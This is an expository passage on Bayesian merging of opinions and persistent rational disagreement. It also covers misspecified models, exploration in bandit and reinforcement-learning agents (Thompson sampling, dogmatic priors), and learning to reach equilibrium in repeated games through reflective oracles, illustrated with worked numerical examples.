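For a sufficiently patient agent, however, almost weak merging is enough. Al-Najjar and Shmaya consider an agent that chooses from a finite set of actions in every period and cares about its average payoff over $N$ periods. If its belief merges almost weakly with the truth, for any $\varepsilon > 0$ and all large enough $N$, the strategy that is best according to its belief has an average payoff within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible under the truth. Mistakes at exceptional times don't matter much because those times are a small fraction of the $N$ periods.

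Strong merging matters for decisions with an unlimited horizon. The uniform agent and the fraction agent would always bet against each other, at any odds, on whether the long-run frequency is a fraction, although no finite number of tosses could settle the bet.

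## Why can people who share all their evidence stay apart?

The uniform agent and the fraction agent never settle their bet about the long-run frequency, but they come to agree about the next toss. Other agents see the same data and still disagree about more ordinary questions, such as the chance of heads tomorrow or whether a vaccine works. In each case, an assumption of the convergence theorems fails. The agents may rule out each other's possibilities, the data may be unable to distinguish two hypotheses, the agents may be unsure what they observed, or the truth may not be among the hypotheses they consider.

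### Ruling out each other's possibilities

Eva gives probability 1/2 to a coin being fair and 1/2 to its probability of heads being 0.6. Finn also gives probability 1/2 to the coin being fair, but gives the other 1/2 to its probability of heads being 0.4. If the coin is fair, both learn this and come to agree. If its probability of heads is 0.6, Eva learns this, but Finn becomes certain that the coin is fair, because 0.5 is the closer of his two candidates. The total variation distance between their forecasts of the entire future starts at 1/2. After a hundred tosses, it is 0.11 if fifty landed heads and 0.88 if sixty did.

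Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, prove that such a distance almost surely goes to one extreme or the other. Their result uses the Lebesgue decomposition, by which any measure $Q$ is a weighted average

$$Q = \delta\, Q_a + (1-\delta)\, Q_s,$$

where $Q_a$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$, and $Q_s$ and $P$ are mutually singular. If $Q$ is Eva's measure and $P$ is Finn's, then $Q_a$ is the fair coin, $Q_s$ is the coin of bias 0.6, and $\delta = 1/2$.

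> **Theorem (consensus-or-polarization law).** Suppose that both agents condition on the same growing stream of observations, that these observations together determine every event the agents consider, and that both measures have regular conditional distributions. Suppose also that $Q$ is locally absolutely continuous with respect to $P$, so every finite history possible under $Q$ is possible under $P$. Then $d_n \to 0$ with $Q$-probability $\delta$, and $d_n \to 1$ with $Q$-probability $1-\delta$.

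To prove this, suppose a coin flip decides whether $Q_a$ or $Q_s$ generates the data. If it is $Q_a$, which is absolutely continuous with respect to both $P$ and $Q$, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem implies that both agents' forecasts approach those of $Q_a$, and so approach each other. If it is $Q_s$, the forecasts of $P$ and $Q_s$ stay at distance 1 because the two measures are mutually singular. The forecasts of $Q$ approach those of $Q_s$, so the distance between the forecasts of $P$ and $Q$ tends to 1.

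Eva is therefore certain that her distance from Finn will not level off at 0.6 or swing up and down forever. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem is the case $\delta = 1$. (The narrow and broad agents from earlier, seen from the broad agent's side, are another case with $\delta = 1/2$.)

Nielsen and Stewart use the law to argue that rational people can polarize. Eva and Finn both update correctly, and rationality requires Eva to give polarization a probability of 1/2. One could reply that rational beliefs ought to be absolutely continuous, but it's hard to say with respect to whose measure. No single measure works for everyone when there are uncountably many possibilities. Absolute continuity also doesn't measure how much people disagree. It fails if one person gives an event probability zero and the other gives it one in a million, but it can hold if they give it probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99.

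In the short run, shared evidence can move people's beliefs further apart even if they rule nothing out. Suppose one person thinks there is a 0.1 probability that a sealed box contains a ring, and another thinks the probability is 0.9. Before a fair coin is tossed, both give probability 1/2 to the claim that it will land heads if the box contains a ring and tails if it doesn't. If the coin lands heads, the claim is true exactly when the box contains a ring, so their probabilities for it become 0.1 and 0.9. Nielsen and Stewart show that evidence moves two people's probabilities for a claim in opposite directions exactly when one thinks the evidence is more likely if the claim is true and the other thinks it is more likely if the claim is false. In this example, though, opening the box would end the disagreement.

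### Hypotheses that the data cannot separate

Suppose two agents learn about a coin only through a reporter, and every report is "heads". Either the coin always lands heads, or it is fair and the reporter mentions only the tosses that land heads. Both hypotheses give each report probability 1, so no report changes the odds between them. An agent who starts with probability 2/3 that the coin always lands heads keeps that probability forever, and so does an agent who starts with 1/3. Yet their forecasts of the reports are identical from the start, because both are certain that every report will be "heads".

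Shared evidence can even widen the gap. Suppose both agents also give probability 0.4 to a third hypothesis, a fair coin with an honest reporter. The first agent gives the always-heads coin 0.4 and the selective reporter 0.2, while the second gives them 0.2 and 0.4. After the same ten reports of "heads", both agents nearly rule out the honest reporter. The first agent's probability for the always-heads coin rises from 0.4 to about 0.67, and the second agent's rises from 0.2 to about 0.33.

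Doob's theorem assumes identifiability, which is missing here. More reports can't make up for that, but a different kind of observation could. For example, an agent who saw one toss land tails would know that the coin doesn't always land heads.

Talking doesn't produce certainty either. *Contagious Misinterpretations* (Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides, 2026) studies agents who average their beliefs with their neighbours' before each new observation. If each agent expects the same data under both of two hypotheses, nobody's odds between them become more extreme than the most extreme odds anyone held at the start.

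### Signals of uncertain meaning

The first section described an agent who learns whether a parameter is A or B from signals $a$ and $b$, each of which matches the parameter with a known probability $q$. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, drop the assumption that the agent knows $q$. Their agent has a probability density $f_A$ for the long-run share of $a$-signals if A is true, and a density $f_B$ for this share if B is true. Both densities are positive everywhere between 0 and 1. If the prior probability of A is $r$ and the share of $a$-signals tends to $\rho$, the agent's probability of A tends to

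$$\frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-r}{r}\cdot\frac{f_B(\rho)}{f_A(\rho)}}.$$

After many signals, only shares close to $\rho$ fit the data, and they fit equally well whether A or B is true. The data therefore favour A over B only to the extent that the agent initially considered a share near $\rho$ more likely under A than under B. When $q$ is known, the corresponding factor in the formula goes to zero or infinity as the surplus of one signal grows, so the agent becomes certain. When $q$ is unknown, the factor approaches a fixed positive number, so the agent always keeps some doubt.

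That doubt can be tiny for one agent and large for another. Suppose two agents give A prior probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. Each is 99% sure that the signals are informative. If they are, the first agent thinks they match the parameter at a rate within 0.005 of 0.70, and the second thinks the rate is within 0.005 of 0.72. Each gives the remaining 1% to the possibility that the signals are uninformative, in which case every share of $a$-signals is equally likely.

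| Long-run share of $a$-signals | First agent's probability of A | Second agent's probability of A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.9998 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.99995 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.30 | 0.00005 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

If the share is 0.70, the first agent's density ratio is about 1/9,900, so it is almost certain of A. The second agent didn't expect this share under either A or B, so it concludes that the signals are uninformative and returns to its prior. Before seeing the signals, each agent is 99% sure that it will learn the truth and that the other won't.

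The gap stays at 1/3 or more even as the 1% and the width of the intervals shrink towards zero and the two expected rates approach each other without the intervals overlapping. Yet both agents' beliefs are then approaching those of agents who know the rate exactly and would agree. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that for every model with known signal probabilities, there are models arbitrarily close to it in which both agents are nearly certain of lasting disagreement.

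People who share all their evidence can still disagree because agreement requires more than learning. To learn, an agent must have a density ratio that is extreme at the shares it expects. Agreement also requires the other agent's ratio to be extreme at those shares, which the other agent may consider almost impossible. In that case, the other agent's ratio is one tiny number divided by another, and a slight change in its beliefs can give the ratio almost any value.

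Whether slight uncertainty prevents agreement depends on how quickly the density falls away from the agent's best guess. Suppose the best guesses for the matching rate are 0.6 and 0.8, both agents start at even odds, and the share of $a$-signals is 0.6. That share is 0.2 away from what the second agent expected under A and 0.4 away from what it expected under B. If its density falls like the inverse square of the distance, its likelihood ratio of B to A is $(0.2/0.4)^2 = 1/4$ and it gives A a probability of 0.8, however small the typical error. The first agent is nearly certain of A, so they end up 0.2 apart. If the second agent instead expects normal errors with standard deviation 0.1, its ratio is about 0.0025 and goes to zero as the standard deviation shrinks, so small normal errors don't prevent agreement.

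The disagreement can also take a long time to appear. In the example from the table, suppose that 70% of the signals are $a$ throughout. After 1,000 signals, both agents give A a probability above 0.999, since the second agent can't yet tell 0.70 from 0.72. After 10,000 signals, the second agent's probability has fallen to about 0.92, and after 20,000 it is 0.67 again. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if agents would agree when they know the signal probabilities, then with small enough uncertainty about those probabilities they will nearly agree for as long a period as one likes, though they may disagree later.

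This is consistent with the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, which covers only events that the observations determine. Both agents' densities are positive everywhere, so their predictive measures are absolutely continuous with respect to each other, and their forecasts of all future signals merge. In the example, both end up forecasting that 70% of signals will be $a$. They can still disagree about whether A is true, because the sequence of signals doesn't determine that. The consensus-or-polarization law explicitly includes the same restriction.

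How reassuring this is depends on what the agents care about. An economist evaluating a policy wants to know its effect, and agreement about which estimates other researchers will publish helps little with that. In *Change My View*, Freeborn (2026) uses models in which people hold several connected beliefs to argue that persuading someone requires bringing their background assumptions about the evidence closer to one's own. He combines a formal model with data from 3,051 debates on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView.

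### Evidence that is itself uncertain

Bayes' rule requires the agent to become certain of what it observed. Someone who glimpses a coin by candlelight may only become 80% sure that it landed heads. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey (not to be confused with Harold Jeffreys) proposed a rule for such cases. The agent keeps its conditional probabilities given each possible observation and averages them with its new probabilities for the observations:

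$$P_{\text{new}}(A) = \sum_E P(A \mid E)\, P_{\text{new}}(E).$$

The sceptic's forecast of heads is 0.2 after a head and 0.1 after a tail, so after this glimpse it is $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.18$. The optimist's forecast is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.88$.

Huttegger (2015), in *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics*, shows that merging can still occur under this rule if the evidence is uncertain but "solid". In the candlelight example, solid evidence leads both agents to adopt the probability 0.8, whatever they thought before. Stewart and Nielsen, in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, list the theorem's conditions. As before, one agent's initial measure $Q$ must be absolutely continuous with respect to the other's. The two agents must also give the same new probabilities to the possible observations at every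 stage, and these probabilities must form a martingale. Finally, events sufficiently improbable under $Q$ must remain improbable at every later stage.

The last condition is hard to satisfy. Suppose an agent thinks a coin is fair, glimpses each toss in turn, and becomes 80% sure of each result, treating the glimpses as independent. After many tosses, it gives nearly all its probability to histories in which about 80% of its impressions are correct, though it gave those histories almost none before the glimpses.

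If the evidence is "fluid", its effect depends on what the agent believed before, and merging can fail. Suppose a glimpse of a coin toss multiplies each agent's odds on heads by four. The sceptic's probability of heads rises from 1/9 to 1/3 and the optimist's from 8/9 to 0.97, so they still disagree about a toss they both saw. Suppose further glimpses of the same toss also favour heads, but become fainter so that the total factor never exceeds ten. The sceptic's probability then never exceeds 0.56, while the optimist's stays at about 0.97 or higher. Huttegger concludes that consensus nearly always emerges in important special cases, but that one should expect lasting rational disagreement in many others.

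### When the truth is not among the candidates

An agent who is certain that signals match the parameter with probability exactly 0.7 considers only two long-run shares of $a$-signals possible, 0.7 and 0.3. If the share is actually 0.6, the agent becomes certain of A and forecasts 0.7 forever. Acemoglu and colleagues object that such an agent attributes the discrepancy to chance and never questions its model, no matter how much data contradicts it.

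This agent has a misspecified model, meaning that the truth is not among its candidates. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, described where the posterior goes in this case. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) gives the theorem in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For independent observations from a true distribution $P_0$, and under regularity conditions, the posterior concentrates on the candidates that minimize

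$$D(P_0 \,\|\, P_\theta).$$

*The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026) points out that the minimum is over the support of the prior, so a candidate that the agent has excluded doesn't count, however well it fits. The closest candidate loses the least likelihood per observation on average, so it eventually has an overwhelming advantage over the others. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) explains that, with a finite list of candidates, this happens if each has positive prior probability and a finite divergence, and one is strictly the closest.

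Suppose a coin has bias 0.6. One agent considers only the biases 0.3 and 0.5, and another considers only 0.7 and 0.9. Each starts with even odds on its two biases.

| Candidate bias | Divergence from 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.192 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 |
| 0.7 | 0.023 |
| 0.9 | 0.311 |

The first agent settles on 0.5 and the second on 0.7. After sixty heads in a hundred tosses, the first agent's odds are about 29 million to one in favor of 0.5, and the second's are about 3 trillion to one in favor of 0.7. Their probabilities of heads on the next toss start at 0.4 and 0.8 and end at 0.5 and 0.7, so the data narrow the gap from 0.4 to 0.2 but never close it. Misspecified agents can also agree on a wrong answer. If the second agent's candidates were 0.5 and 0.9, both agents would become certain of 0.5.

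If two candidates are equally close to the truth, the posterior need not converge, as Berk showed with an example. Suppose a coin is fair, and an agent considers only the biases 0.4 and 0.6. Each head multiplies the odds of 0.6 against 0.4 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the odds depend only on the difference between the number of heads and tails. After 10,000 tosses, these numbers typically differ by around a hundred, and there is a 91% chance that the agent is more than 99% sure of one of the two wrong answers. But the difference returns to zero infinitely often, so the agent keeps changing its mind.

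*Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extends Berk's result to models with infinitely many parameters. Its conditions on the prior probability near the closest candidates and on the size of the model also determine how fast the posterior concentrates. When an agent's actions influence its data, the closest candidate can depend on those actions, a case the next section discusses.

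Agents can also pass on a misreading of the data to each other. In the model of Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides, agents observe private signals and exchange both their beliefs and their interpretations, meaning what data they would expect under each hypothesis. They revise their interpretations only through conversation, never by checking them against data. Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides prove that everyone's interpretations converge to a weighted geometric average of the initial ones. Beliefs then concentrate on the hypothesis whose expected data, under this shared interpretation, are closest in Kullback–Leibler divergence to a weighted average of everyone's data.

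In their main example, two communities with 70% vaccination coverage ask whether a vaccine is effective. Unvaccinated people make up 30% of severe cases in the first community and 70% in the second. The first community has a moderate standard and counts the vaccine as effective if this share is above 50%. The second expects nearly perfect protection, so its threshold is 64%. Averaging beliefs gives the second community's data a weight of 5/8. If the communities share only their beliefs, both narrowly conclude that the vaccine is effective.

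If the communities also share interpretations, and the second has most of the influence over them, the common threshold is 0.63. The weighted average of the data is $3/8 \times 0.3 + 5/8 \times 0.7 = 0.55$, which is below the threshold, so both become certain that the vaccine is ineffective. The second community's demanding standard makes the first community's data look like much stronger evidence against the vaccine. In this example the vaccine works in one community and not in the other, so no single answer is right for both. When there is one true answer, sharing interpretations can correct agents who misread their own data if an accurate reading dominates, but can lead everyone to a false hypothesis if a misreading dominates.

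## What changes when the agent's actions decide what it observes?

In every example so far, the data did not depend on what the agent did. A doctor who chooses a treatment, however, sees how her patient fares on one drug but not how the patient would have fared on another. The convergence theorems still hold for agents who act, but they cover only forecasts about the course of action the agent actually follows, so an agent can stay wrong about the alternatives forever without seeing a surprising result.

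### An arm that nobody pulls

Suppose an agent chooses between two slot machines in every round. This is called a bandit problem, and the machines are called arms. The agent knows that the first arm pays a dollar with probability 0.5. The second pays a dollar with probability 0.9 if it is good and 0.1 if it is bad. An agent that gives the good case probability 0.3 expects $0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.34$ dollars from the second arm. If it cares only about the next payment, it pulls the first arm. It then learns nothing about the second, so it makes the same choice in every later round. An agent that gives the good case probability 0.1 expects 0.18 dollars from the second arm and does the same.

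If the second arm is good, each agent gives up an average of 0.40 dollars a round. Their beliefs about it stay at 0.3 and 0.1, and no observation contradicts either. This doesn't conflict with the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. Both agents only ever pull the first arm, so their forecasts of everything they will see are identical and correct from the start, and they are wrong only about what they would see if they pulled the second arm.

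An agent that values future payments has a reason to experiment. Suppose each round counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. One plan is to pull the second arm once, stay with it if it pays, and otherwise return to the first arm for good. With prior 0.3, this plan has an expected payment of 0.34 in the first round and 0.58 in every later round, so it beats the first arm's steady 0.50 if $\gamma$ is above 2/3. The best plan also lets the agent switch arms later, which makes the second arm worth trying once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.64. With prior 0.1, the threshold is about 0.92. At $\gamma = 0.8$, an agent with prior 0.3 therefore tries the second arm, while an agent with prior 0.1 never does.

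Even the first agent may not learn the truth. If the arm is good, the first pull still fails with probability 0.1. The agent's belief that the arm is good then drops from 0.3 to about 0.045, and it goes back to the known arm forever. A later run of failures can also make it switch back, so the total probability that it permanently abandons a good arm is 1/9.

Deliberate exploration solves the problem in this simple case. Leike mentions agents who explore with probability $1/t$ in round $t$ and otherwise pull the arm that looks better. Because the sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \cdots$ is infinite, such an agent tries both arms infinitely often, and its belief converges to the truth. It explores only about fourteen times in the first million rounds.

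### Merging along the agent's own path

Leike studies a much more general setting. In each round the agent takes an action and then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the list of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A *policy* $\pi$ gives the probabilities of the next action after each history, and an environment $\nu$ gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward after each history and action. The probability of a history depends on both the policy and the environment, so we write $\nu^\pi$ for the measure they produce together.

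The agent has a countable class of candidate environments and gives each one a positive prior weight $w(\nu)$. For any fixed policy, its predictive measure is the mixture

$$\xi^\pi = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu^\pi.$$

If the true environment $\mu$ is in the class, then $\xi^\pi(A) \ge w(\mu)\,\mu^\pi(A)$ for every event $A$. This is the grain-of-truth condition from passive prediction, so the Blackwell–Dubins theorem implies that the agent's forecasts merge strongly with the truth while it follows $\pi$.

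The same is true of its estimates of how well it will do. The value $V_\nu^\pi$ of a policy is the expected discounted sum of future rewards, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Total variation distance limits how far such expected values can differ, so

$$V_\xi^\pi - V_\mu^\pi \to 0 \quad \mu^\pi\text{-almost surely}.$$

If the agent looks only a bounded distance ahead, weak merging is enough for this.

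Convergence requires the agent to evaluate the same policy that generates its data, so reinforcement-learning researchers call it *on-policy* convergence. An agent can therefore value its own policy correctly without learning that another policy is much better. In the two-armed example, the agent correctly values "always pull the first arm" at 0.5, but its estimate for "always pull the second arm" stays at 0.34 when the true value is 0.9.

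### Priors that prevent exploration

A prior that gives every environment positive weight doesn't guarantee exploration. Leike shows this with a class that contains all computable environments. He takes any computable deterministic policy $\pi$, however bad, and a small number $\varepsilon$. For each environment, he constructs a twin that behaves identically as long as the agent follows $\pi$, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. He then transfers a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of each environment's prior weight to its twin.

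While the agent follows $\pi$, an environment and its twin give every observation the same probability, so the data never change the odds between them. The agent always expects a value of at most $\varepsilon$ from deviating, so it will follow $\pi$ as long as it expects more than $\varepsilon$ from doing so.

Leike calls such priors *dogmatic*. In one of his examples, the agent predicts a sequence of bits and gets a reward of 1 for each correct prediction. If $\pi$ is right on every third bit, it earns 1/3 on average, while guessing at random would earn 1/2. A suitable dogmatic prior still makes the agent follow $\pi$ forever. This agent fails to explore because it cares about the future, unlike the agents in the two-armed example, which ignored it. An agent that cares only about the next reward would stop following $\pi$, because whenever it expects $\pi$ to get the next bit wrong, trying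 something else can't lower the reward it expects.

These priors are contrived, but Laurent Orseau proved that the problem doesn't depend on them. If the class contains all computable environments, no Bayes-optimal agent learns to act optimally in all of them, whatever its prior. An agent is Bayes-optimal if its policy maximizes expected discounted reward under its own beliefs. Leike's proof uses on-policy convergence to show that the agent fails.

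Let $\mu$ be a deterministic environment in which one action pays 1/2 every round. A second action starts a stretch of zero rewards long enough to cover nearly all of the future that the agent cares about. Suppose the agent took the second action infinitely often in $\mu$. At those times the true value of its policy would be close to 0, so by on-policy convergence its own estimate would also approach 0. But the posterior weight of $\mu$ never falls below $w(\mu)$, because $\mu$ gave every observation probability 1. The agent could get 1/2 in $\mu$ by avoiding the second action, so it always estimates the value of its best available plan to be at least $w(\mu)/2$. This is a contradiction, so the agent eventually stops exploring.

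Another environment could be identical to $\mu$ up to that point, but with exploring afterwards leading to a reward of 1 in every round. The agent would have seen the same history, so it would behave the same way and earn 1/2 forever. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

Bayes-optimal agents do better in smaller classes of environments. Leike cites a result of Hutter's for environments that have finitely many states and in which the agent eventually reaches every state from any other, whatever its policy. A Bayes-optimal agent learns to act optimally in these environments if its prior covers only them and it looks further and further ahead as time passes. Exploring then takes up a vanishing share of the future the agent plans for.

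### What Thompson sampling secures

In 1933, William Thompson proposed a different way of acting on a posterior. The agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. In the two-armed example, an agent that assigns the good case a prior probability of 0.1 draws it with probability 0.1 at first, and pulls the second arm whenever it does. If the second arm is good, the posterior probability of the good case almost surely doesn't go to zero, so the agent pulls that arm infinitely often and learns the truth.

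Leike proves that under Thompson sampling, for any countable class that contains the true environment, the expected gap between the value of the agent's policy and the best achievable value goes to zero. He also gives an example in which the gap doesn't go to zero almost surely. In that example, a path to higher reward might open at some future date. The agent checks for it less and less often but never stops, and each check reduces its reward by a fixed amount.

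The guarantee compares the agent with the best it could still do *from where it is*. Suppose one first action leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. If it chooses badly, nothing it does later can raise its reward, so its policy counts as optimal from then on. No way of choosing avoids this risk. Leike shows that if the environment lets agents recover from mistakes, and the discounting meets some technical conditions, a Thompson-sampling agent's average reward per round approaches that of the best policy.

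Exploration can also lose more reward than it gains. Suppose an agent has 101 arms. The first always gives a reward of 0.99, one unknown arm among the others always gives 1, and the rest give nothing. Thompson sampling tries about fifty arms before it finds the best one. It then needs roughly 5,000 rounds to make up the lost reward, because the best arm gives only 0.01 more per round than the first. An agent with $\gamma = 0.95$ would get more expected discounted reward by always choosing the first arm, even though it would never learn which arm is best.

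### Are the leading candidates themselves accurate?

Merging concerns the agent's overall forecast, which averages over all its candidates. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* proves a stronger result about the individual candidates that the agent considers most likely. Rank the candidates by posterior weight and keep the top ones until their combined weight exceeds some fixed level, such as 0.95. If the truth $P$ has positive prior weight, then

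$$\max_{Q \text{ in the top set}} d_{TV}\big(P(\cdot \mid x^n),\, Q(\cdot \mid x^n)\big) \to 0 \quad P\text{-almost surely}.$$

The paper calls this lemma "Merging of Top Opinions". Roughly, it holds because each candidate either merges with the truth or loses all its posterior weight. The full proof is more involved because the top set can change with every observation. One step shows that the limits of the posterior weights almost surely add up to 1, so no weight can keep moving to new candidates forever.

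The restriction to the top set matters because the worst surviving candidate's predictions may never improve. Suppose a coin always lands heads, and the agent gives this hypothesis a prior weight of 1/2. For each whole number $k \ge 1$, it gives weight $2^{-(k+1)}$ to the hypothesis that the coin lands heads $k$ times and tails ever after. After each head, some surviving candidate is certain that the next toss will land tails. But after six heads the true hypothesis has a posterior weight of 0.97, so it makes up the 95% set by itself.

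The paper uses the lemma to design a cautious agent. In each round, the agent considers only the top set and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value over that set. This pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent sometimes lets a mentor choose its action. A second lemma extends on-policy convergence to policies that the agent follows only part of the time. It applies if the agent, from certain times on, always gives each action at least a fixed fraction of the probability the other policy gives it. The agent can then learn what following the mentor would be worth. In the limit, its policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's, and the probability that it lets the mentor choose goes to zero. The proof assumes that the true environment and the mentor's policy are on the agent's countable lists.

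### When the environment contains other learners

The environment may consist of other agents who are also learning. Kalai and Lehrer studied this case in 1993 for games that the same players repeat forever. Each player knows the payoffs, has a belief about the others' strategies and maximizes its expected discounted payoff given that belief. Suppose the true probability measure over the course of play is absolutely continuous with respect to each player's belief. Kalai and Lehrer proved that, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, play then eventually resembles an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy alone.

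The main step is merging, through which each player's forecasts of actual play become accurate. Each player therefore ends up responding almost optimally to what the others do. Players may still be wrong about how the others would react to a move that nobody makes. Play is then nearly the same as in an equilibrium where the others would react as each player expects.

Leike illustrates the theorem with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect in every round. Each gets 3/4 if both cooperate and 1/4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. Each player believes the other will cooperate until some planned date, or possibly forever, but will defect permanently after any defection. If a player gives every such strategy positive probability, its best response is a strategy of the same kind. Each player therefore gives positive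 probability to the strategy the other actually uses. They end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever from some date. If we add "copy the other player's last move" to the strategies they consider possible, the best response may not be one of those strategies, and the theorem no longer applies.

This fragility is typical. Each player's belief has to cover the other's strategy, which is itself a best response to the other's belief. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) use the term *grain of truth problem* for the search for a rich class of strategies that contains its own best responses.

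John Nachbar showed why it is hard for players to learn to predict each other while playing best responses to their beliefs. Consider matching pennies, in which two players each show one side of a coin. The first player wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose the first player uses a deterministic strategy, and its belief gives positive probability to the opponent strategy that always shows the opposite side. Against that opponent, the first player would lose every round. But it would also learn to predict the opponent's next move, which would let it win the next round. Its strategy is therefore not a best response to its belief. Nachbar's theorem extends this argument to a large family of games, and to randomized strategies if each has a deterministic counterpart in the class of strategies considered.

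Dean Foster and Peyton Young reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. In matching pennies, a rational player randomizes only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected payoff. If we add a small random amount, drawn from a continuous distribution, to each payoff, exact ties have probability zero, so the players don't randomize. They then either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit their predictions, and play doesn't approach equilibrium.

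### The answer from reflective oracles

Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein, building on Paul Christiano's ideas, found a way to avoid the circularity. A *reflective oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than $p$?", where the program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle may answer at random if the probability is exactly $p$, which prevents contradictions. For example, a program could use the oracle to check whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0, and then output the less likely one. Any fixed answer would be false, but if the oracle answers with a fair coin flip, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the case where a random answer is allowed.

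The relevant class contains every strategy that a randomizing program with access to the oracle can carry out. It includes all computable strategies, a Bayesian mixture over the class and the best responses to that mixture. Each player's belief can therefore cover opponents who reason the same way the player does. According to Leike, Nachbar's theorem does not apply because the class contains randomized strategies with no deterministic counterpart in it. Foster and Young's argument does not apply either, because the class is countable and so does not allow arbitrary continuous perturbations. The oracle can also make the values of two actions exactly equal.

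Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein announced a solution along these lines in 2016, but it dealt mainly with players who use Thompson sampling in unknown games. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike, write that the earlier paper didn't fully formulate or prove an answer to Kalai and Lehrer's own problem. They provide one, and show that Bayesian players with suitable beliefs over this class approach equilibrium in any known repeated game. In matching pennies, this means the players end up randomizing, although Bayesian rationality doesn't require them to.

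Players who don't know the game may never learn to play it well. Leike describes two players of matching pennies who don't know the rules. The first repeatedly shows heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins one third. The second player could win every round, but neither player changes strategy because their dogmatic priors lead each to expect that any change will bring zero reward forever. If the players use Thompson sampling instead, the probability that each is playing within $\varepsilon$ of a best response tends to 1, even if the game is unknown.

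No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. A program can compute a sequence of approximations that converges to one, but it can't determine how close it is at any step. Approaching an equilibrium also doesn't guarantee a good one, since permanent defection is one of the equilibria of the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

### Agents who forecast their own actions

All of these agents treat their own choices as outside the world they predict. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) drops this separation. Its "embedded" agent has a prior over universes, each of which specifies the agent's behaviour as well as everything else, and it forecasts its next action in the same way as its next observation. If the true universe has positive prior weight, the agent's joint forecasts of actions and observations merge with the true distribution.

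For such an agent, its own action can be evidence about what others will do. Consider one round of the prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy of the agent. Suppose the agent thinks the near-copy will match its choice with probability $q$, whether it cooperates or defects. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of $\tfrac34 q$, and defecting has $(1-q) + \tfrac14 q$, so cooperation looks better if $q$ is above 2/3. This is the reasoning of evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what one would expect after learning that one had taken it. Causal decision theory counts only the effects of the action, and it recommends defecting because the agent's choice doesn't cause the near-copy's.

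Meulemans and colleagues prove that if each agent's prior covers the true universe, the agents' play approaches what they call a *subjective embedded equilibrium*. In it, each agent's policy is approximately a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. They use reflective oracles to construct agents that meet this condition because their prior covers all computable universes. This prior gives more weight to universes with short descriptions, and a universe that contains similar agents has a shorter description, so the agents expect some similarity from the start.

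The equilibrium is "subjective" because, as in the two-armed example, merging makes the agent's forecasts accurate only for the actions it takes. If the agent always cooperates, it never tests its belief about what the copy would do if the agent defected, yet its decision to cooperate depends on this belief.

### Misspecified agents who act

By Berk's theorem, a passive agent with a misspecified model settles on the candidates closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the agent acts, its behaviour affects the data, so which candidate is closest can depend on what it does, and what it does depends on its belief. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, look for points where the two are consistent. In a *Berk–Nash equilibrium*,

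- the agent's strategy is optimal given its belief, and
- the belief puts probability one on the candidates closest to the truth, where the divergence weights each situation and action by how often it occurs under that strategy.

For example, suppose an agent can run a project cautiously or boldly. A success is worth 1 if the agent is cautious and 3 if it is bold, but each bold attempt costs 1. The agent wrongly assumes that the probability of success, $\theta$, is the same either way, so it prefers to be bold if $3\theta - 1 > \theta$, or $\theta > 1/2$. In fact, cautious projects succeed with probability 0.4 and bold ones with probability 0.7.

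The agent's belief settles on 0.4 if it is always cautious and on 0.7 if it is always bold. In each case, its behavior looks right given its belief, so both are equilibria, although the bold agent earns 1.1 per project on average and the cautious one only 0.4.

If we swap the two probabilities, neither pure strategy is stable. Being bold lowers the agent's estimate until caution looks better, and being cautious then raises it again. The agent's belief settles on a success rate of 0.5, and the agent becomes certain of this rate even though neither option has it. At 0.5 the two options look equally good, and the agent is bold two thirds of the time.

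Esponda and Pouzo apply the idea to problems in which actions also affect the agent's future circumstances. In one example, a worker doesn't realize that she is more likely to lose her job when new jobs are scarce. She searches mostly in bad times and takes what she sees then as typical, so she becomes too pessimistic and accepts wages that are too low. In another, an investor doesn't realize that shocks to her preferences and to productivity are correlated. She invests more when productivity is low, so she underestimates productivity and ends up investing too little.

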